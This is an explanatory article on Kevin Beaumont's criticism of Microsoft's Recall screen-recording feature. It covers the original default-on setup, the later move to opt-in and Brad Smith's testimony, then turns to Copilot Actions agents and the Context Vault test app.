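In early June 2024 Beaumont posted a picture of the setup screen for Copilot+ PCs. Recall was already on, and the screen had no button to refuse it. Buyers could only tick a box to open Settings after setup and look for the switch there. Anyone who didn't tick the box would have had a PC that recorded the screen from the first day. Beaumont credited Tom Warren, a journalist at The Verge, who also reported in *Microsoft windows recall ai screenshots security privacy issues* that setup turned Recall on and gave no direct way to refuse it.

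Beaumont cared about the default because of the people who would never change it. He suggested that readers who doubted Recall was that harmful visit their parents or grandparents, look at what software had appeared on the family PC in the past year, and run an antivirus scan. He gave no figures, but his point is plausible. People who don't notice unwanted software are unlikely to look for the setting that turns Recall off, and they are also the most likely to have malware.

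Beaumont reported that Recall was also on by default on PCs managed through Intune, a Microsoft service that many employers use to apply settings to all their PCs at once. To switch it off, he said, administrators had to enable a policy called DisableAIDataAnalysis. Microsoft had also apparently renamed the matching setting in Group Policy, an older tool for the same job, without correcting its documentation, so administrators who followed the instructions might not have found the setting.

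Beaumont thought Microsoft, in its documentation, treated customers who declined Recall as people who weren't ready for AI yet. One of his readers responded to the phrase "until they're ready" with "That is not how consent works." Beaumont noticed something similar in a Windows pop-up about making Bing his search engine. The choices were more or less to change now or later, which he found "cheap and seedy".

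### His demands and what became of them

At the end of May 2024, Beaumont asked Microsoft to withdraw Recall, rework it and review the decisions that had led to it. He added the demands about future nudging and business policies on 7 June, after Microsoft announced that Recall would be opt-in.

| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Withdraw Recall and rework it | Met: Microsoft withdrew it in June 2024 and released a rebuilt version in April 2025 |
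| Make it "really optional" | Met: it stays off until the user turns it on |
| Keep it off by default on business PCs | Met: Microsoft removes it by default from managed PCs |
| Promise not to "sneak" users into enabling it later | No public promise known |
| Review the internal decisions behind it | No published review known |

Microsoft's documentation supports the second outcome. According to Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall*, users "need to opt in to saving snapshots" before they can use the feature. Microsoft repeats this wording on its privacy page and adds that users can pause or turn off snapshot saving at any time.

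"Off by default" may not quite describe the June 2024 change. A reader of Beaumont's thread pointed out that the revised setup page had no highlighted button for people to click mindlessly, and wondered whether a page without a default could be "off by default". Making everyone choose is much fairer than the first design, but buyers who don't understand the question still have to answer it.

The promise about nudging matters because Microsoft can change a default or add a reminder in any Windows update. Several readers expected the company to quietly restore its original plan once the anger passed. One repeated a claim that a test update had already turned Recall back on, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single post without details. Beaumont doubted that Microsoft could return to the original plan. He has been right so far, since Recall is still opt-in more than two years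 later.

### Brad Smith's testimony

On 13 June 2024, six days after the change, Microsoft's president told a House committee that the company had designed Recall to be off by default. Beaumont wrote that this was "not true". Microsoft had said in its documentation that Recall would be on, and it had backtracked only after an outcry.

The setup screen and the Intune policy support Beaumont's account of the original design. Smith may have meant the design as it stood on the day of the hearing. If so, he described the current plan correctly but left out how Microsoft had arrived at it. Beaumont only paraphrased the testimony, so Smith's exact words might make the claim look better or worse.

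Beaumont had already objected to Smith's written statement, which he read the day before. He thought a passage about "a feature change" was Smith congratulating Microsoft over Recall without naming it, although the company had not yet put the promised changes into the product. He said nobody challenged Smith at the hearing because the committee members didn't know the details. Microsoft withdrew Recall later that day. Beaumont welcomed the decision but thought the company should have announced it before or during the hearing.

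Microsoft signed the Secure by Design pledge, run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a few weeks before Smith praised Recall as secure design. Beaumont first mocked the company for signing the pledge and then building Recall. He soon added that this reflected more on the pledge than on Microsoft. He thought the pledge was a good idea but extremely limited in scope.

### The case for Recall

In his May post, Beaumont wrote that Recall would be great for a manager with too much to do, who could instantly find what they had been working on a month earlier. But he thought such people were a tiny part of the Windows audience. He could imagine an "entirely, really optional feature" for them, if Microsoft built and explained it with great care. Willison liked this argument for keeping the feature available without turning it on for everyone.

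Some of Beaumont's readers discussed who else might benefit. One said her husband, a product manager like her, could see the use of a tool that found a document somebody had once sent him. Charles Stross replied that computers had offered file search for decades. She answered that the document might no longer be on the computer, because people at work send things through half a dozen tools. Recall solves that problem because it saves whatever appears on the screen. But even her husband would not have used it, because of the privacy risk.

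People with memory difficulties may have more to gain. Stross, who otherwise called Recall a disaster, could imagine it helping people with advancing dementia in a care home, provided they had no access to credit cards. Another reader had helped a woman with a neurological condition use her computer, in calls that lasted at least an hour, and thought a "constant coach" would have been wonderful for her.

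Recall can bring back an old screen, but it doesn't coach users, who have to know what to search for and what to do next. Opt-in is also harder to apply here, because someone with advanced dementia may not understand what they are agreeing to, so a relative or carer would probably decide for them. Stross's condition about credit cards is sensible, because the same person may also be an easy target for fraud.

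Muffett, who did not think the idea was inherently disastrous, also worried that "ripping into it at speed" would not lead to considered development. Hasty criticism can be bad criticism, and Beaumont published his first post before he had the software. But the launch was then only weeks away, and slower criticism might have come after the first customers were already using Recall. Beaumont also held back technical details in May to give Microsoft time to act.

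### What opt-in can and cannot do

Making Recall opt-in greatly reduces the number of people at risk. Under 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs can run it. Microsoft has not published how many owners of those PCs turn it on, but if one in five did, fewer than 2 percent of all Windows 11 PCs would be keeping a history. If Recall had been on by default, as Microsoft first planned, the share could have been close to 10 percent.

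Only the person at the PC gets to choose whether to turn Recall on, though. A friend whose messages appear on the screen hasn't agreed to have them saved, and an abusive partner who can sign in as the owner can also turn Recall on. One of Beaumont's readers had a similar problem at work. Outside suppliers connected to the company's machines to provide support, and the company couldn't control whether Recall was running on the suppliers' PCs. The reader wanted remote-access software that would block the connection if it was.

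An intruder might also turn Recall on. In June 2024 Beaumont reported that he could enable the first version remotely, even on a PC without the required chip, and that he had found a way to disable its taskbar icon. The rebuilt version checks the hardware and asks for a face or fingerprint during setup, which should make this much harder. Opt-in therefore depends on the same security as the rest of Recall, because it offers little protection if an intruder can turn the feature on.

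### Why Beaumont thinks Microsoft built it

Many of Beaumont's readers suspected a hidden purpose, such as targeted advertising, government surveillance or satisfying Saudi investors. Beaumont rejected the theory about investors and thought Microsoft had probably just signed deals with AMD, Dell and other companies to sell the new laptops. He said the company wasn't being evil. In his view, middle-aged business leaders who couldn't remember what they had been doing had built a product to solve their own problem, in a "bubble" where everyone seemed to have it.

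Secrecy would have made that mistake harder to catch. Beaumont said he had been told that Microsoft's security and privacy staff hadn't received Recall, because the company had not made it widely available internally. He also described constant dissent on Yammer, the company's internal discussion network. Executives presented Recall to the world's press anyway, and by then the laptops were already boxed. His sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check this part of his account, but it is consistent with press reports that Recall was developed in secret and with the lack of any public test before the planned launch.

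In a later exchange with Eva Galperin, he was harsher, writing that Microsoft "will have known the problems" and had gone ahead anyway, which suggested "a feeling of a blank cheque with AI". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives simply didn't understand their customers. Both could be true if specialists knew about the risks and executives didn't listen, but Beaumont offered no document or named witness to show that this happened. His account of Microsoft's motives is therefore much weaker than his account of the software, which other people could test.

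He was also sure that Recall would damage Microsoft's brands. He worried first about Copilot, then decided in June 2024 that the company was "crashing the Windows consumer brand". He had seen thousands of hostile comments under videos, and a contact at a European retailer had told him that customers had pre-ordered fewer than a thousand Copilot+ PCs. This annoyed him partly because he liked the laptops and thought other work on Windows 11 had improved security. Angry comments and one retailer's orders are too little evidence to measure damage to a brand as large as Windows. His earlier prediction about Copilot has held up better, at least for the Copilot+ name, which is fading.

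### Copilot and agents with access to files

Microsoft has since expanded Copilot in Windows. In October 2025 it announced Copilot Actions, an experimental feature described in Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The feature uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for the user. The user describes a task, and the agent clicks and types in desktop and web applications to complete it. Members of the Windows Insider Program began to receive the feature in November.

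Unlike Recall, which records what the user has seen, Copilot Actions can change the user's files. When a user enables it, the agent can read and write files in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Videos and Music folders, according to an article quoted by Slashdot. Microsoft warns that the feature may affect the device's security and that AI can "hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs".

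Beaumont's known remarks about Copilot elsewhere in Windows are short and less developed than his case against Recall. Ars Technica's November 2025 report on Copilot Actions quotes him comparing the feature to macros, the small programs inside Office documents that criminals have long used to spread malware. He said Microsoft's warnings about macros had never worked well.

Users have to turn Copilot Actions on, as Beaumont wanted for Recall, and they see a warning first. But people enabled dangerous macros despite warnings because they wanted to read the document. Users may similarly turn on an agent to get a tedious job done, without understanding the risk.

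Microsoft's answer is to contain the agent. In *Copilot on Windows* (2025), Microsoft says the agent works in its own workspace, rather like a second desktop, apart from the user's session, and calls this workspace "contained, policy-controlled, and auditable". Slashdot adds that users must approve requests for data and that the system logs every action. The first version of Recall had no such log. A log helps people find out what went wrong, but it doesn't restore a deleted file or bring back a stolen one. The separate workspace limits what the agent can reach, but the agent can still open the folders where many people keep their most important files.

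### Second thoughts at Microsoft and Context Vault

Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, cites sources who attributed the rethink reported in January 2026 to Recall's failure to deliver the intended experience. Microsoft was reportedly looking for a way to develop the idea further, perhaps under another name. Because the sources were unnamed, these reports are weaker evidence than a public admission that the company had pushed AI too far.

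Microsoft's separate test app stores only what users choose to save. Windows Latest found it in October 2026 through an unlisted Microsoft Store page. Some reports call it Project Pantheon, its codename, and others call it Context Vault, the name Microsoft used in testing. Huculak and TechRadar both make clear that this is one product.

Users can save web pages, files, screenshots, copied text, audio and video, then search them or ask an AI model about them. Users have to install the app themselves. In June 2024 one of Beaumont's readers had suggested much the same thing, a "remember this" button on the taskbar.

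With this design, users decide each time whether to save something, whereas with Recall they agree once and it then records for months. A thief would find less in the store, and a friend's message would be there only if the user had chosen to save it. The drawback is that users have to know in advance what they will want later. People with poor memories, who might need such a tool most, may also forget to save things.

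Context Vault could also bring new risks. The version Huculak describes can use AI models in the cloud, so it doesn't need the special chip and could run on far more PCs than Recall. Beaumont had praised Microsoft for keeping Recall's processing on the device, and Context Vault may lose that advantage. It also includes a connection that other companies' AI tools could use to read what the user has saved. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them for a public release.

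Microsoft has not announced the app or said whether it will replace Recall, and Beaumont does not appear to have commented on it.
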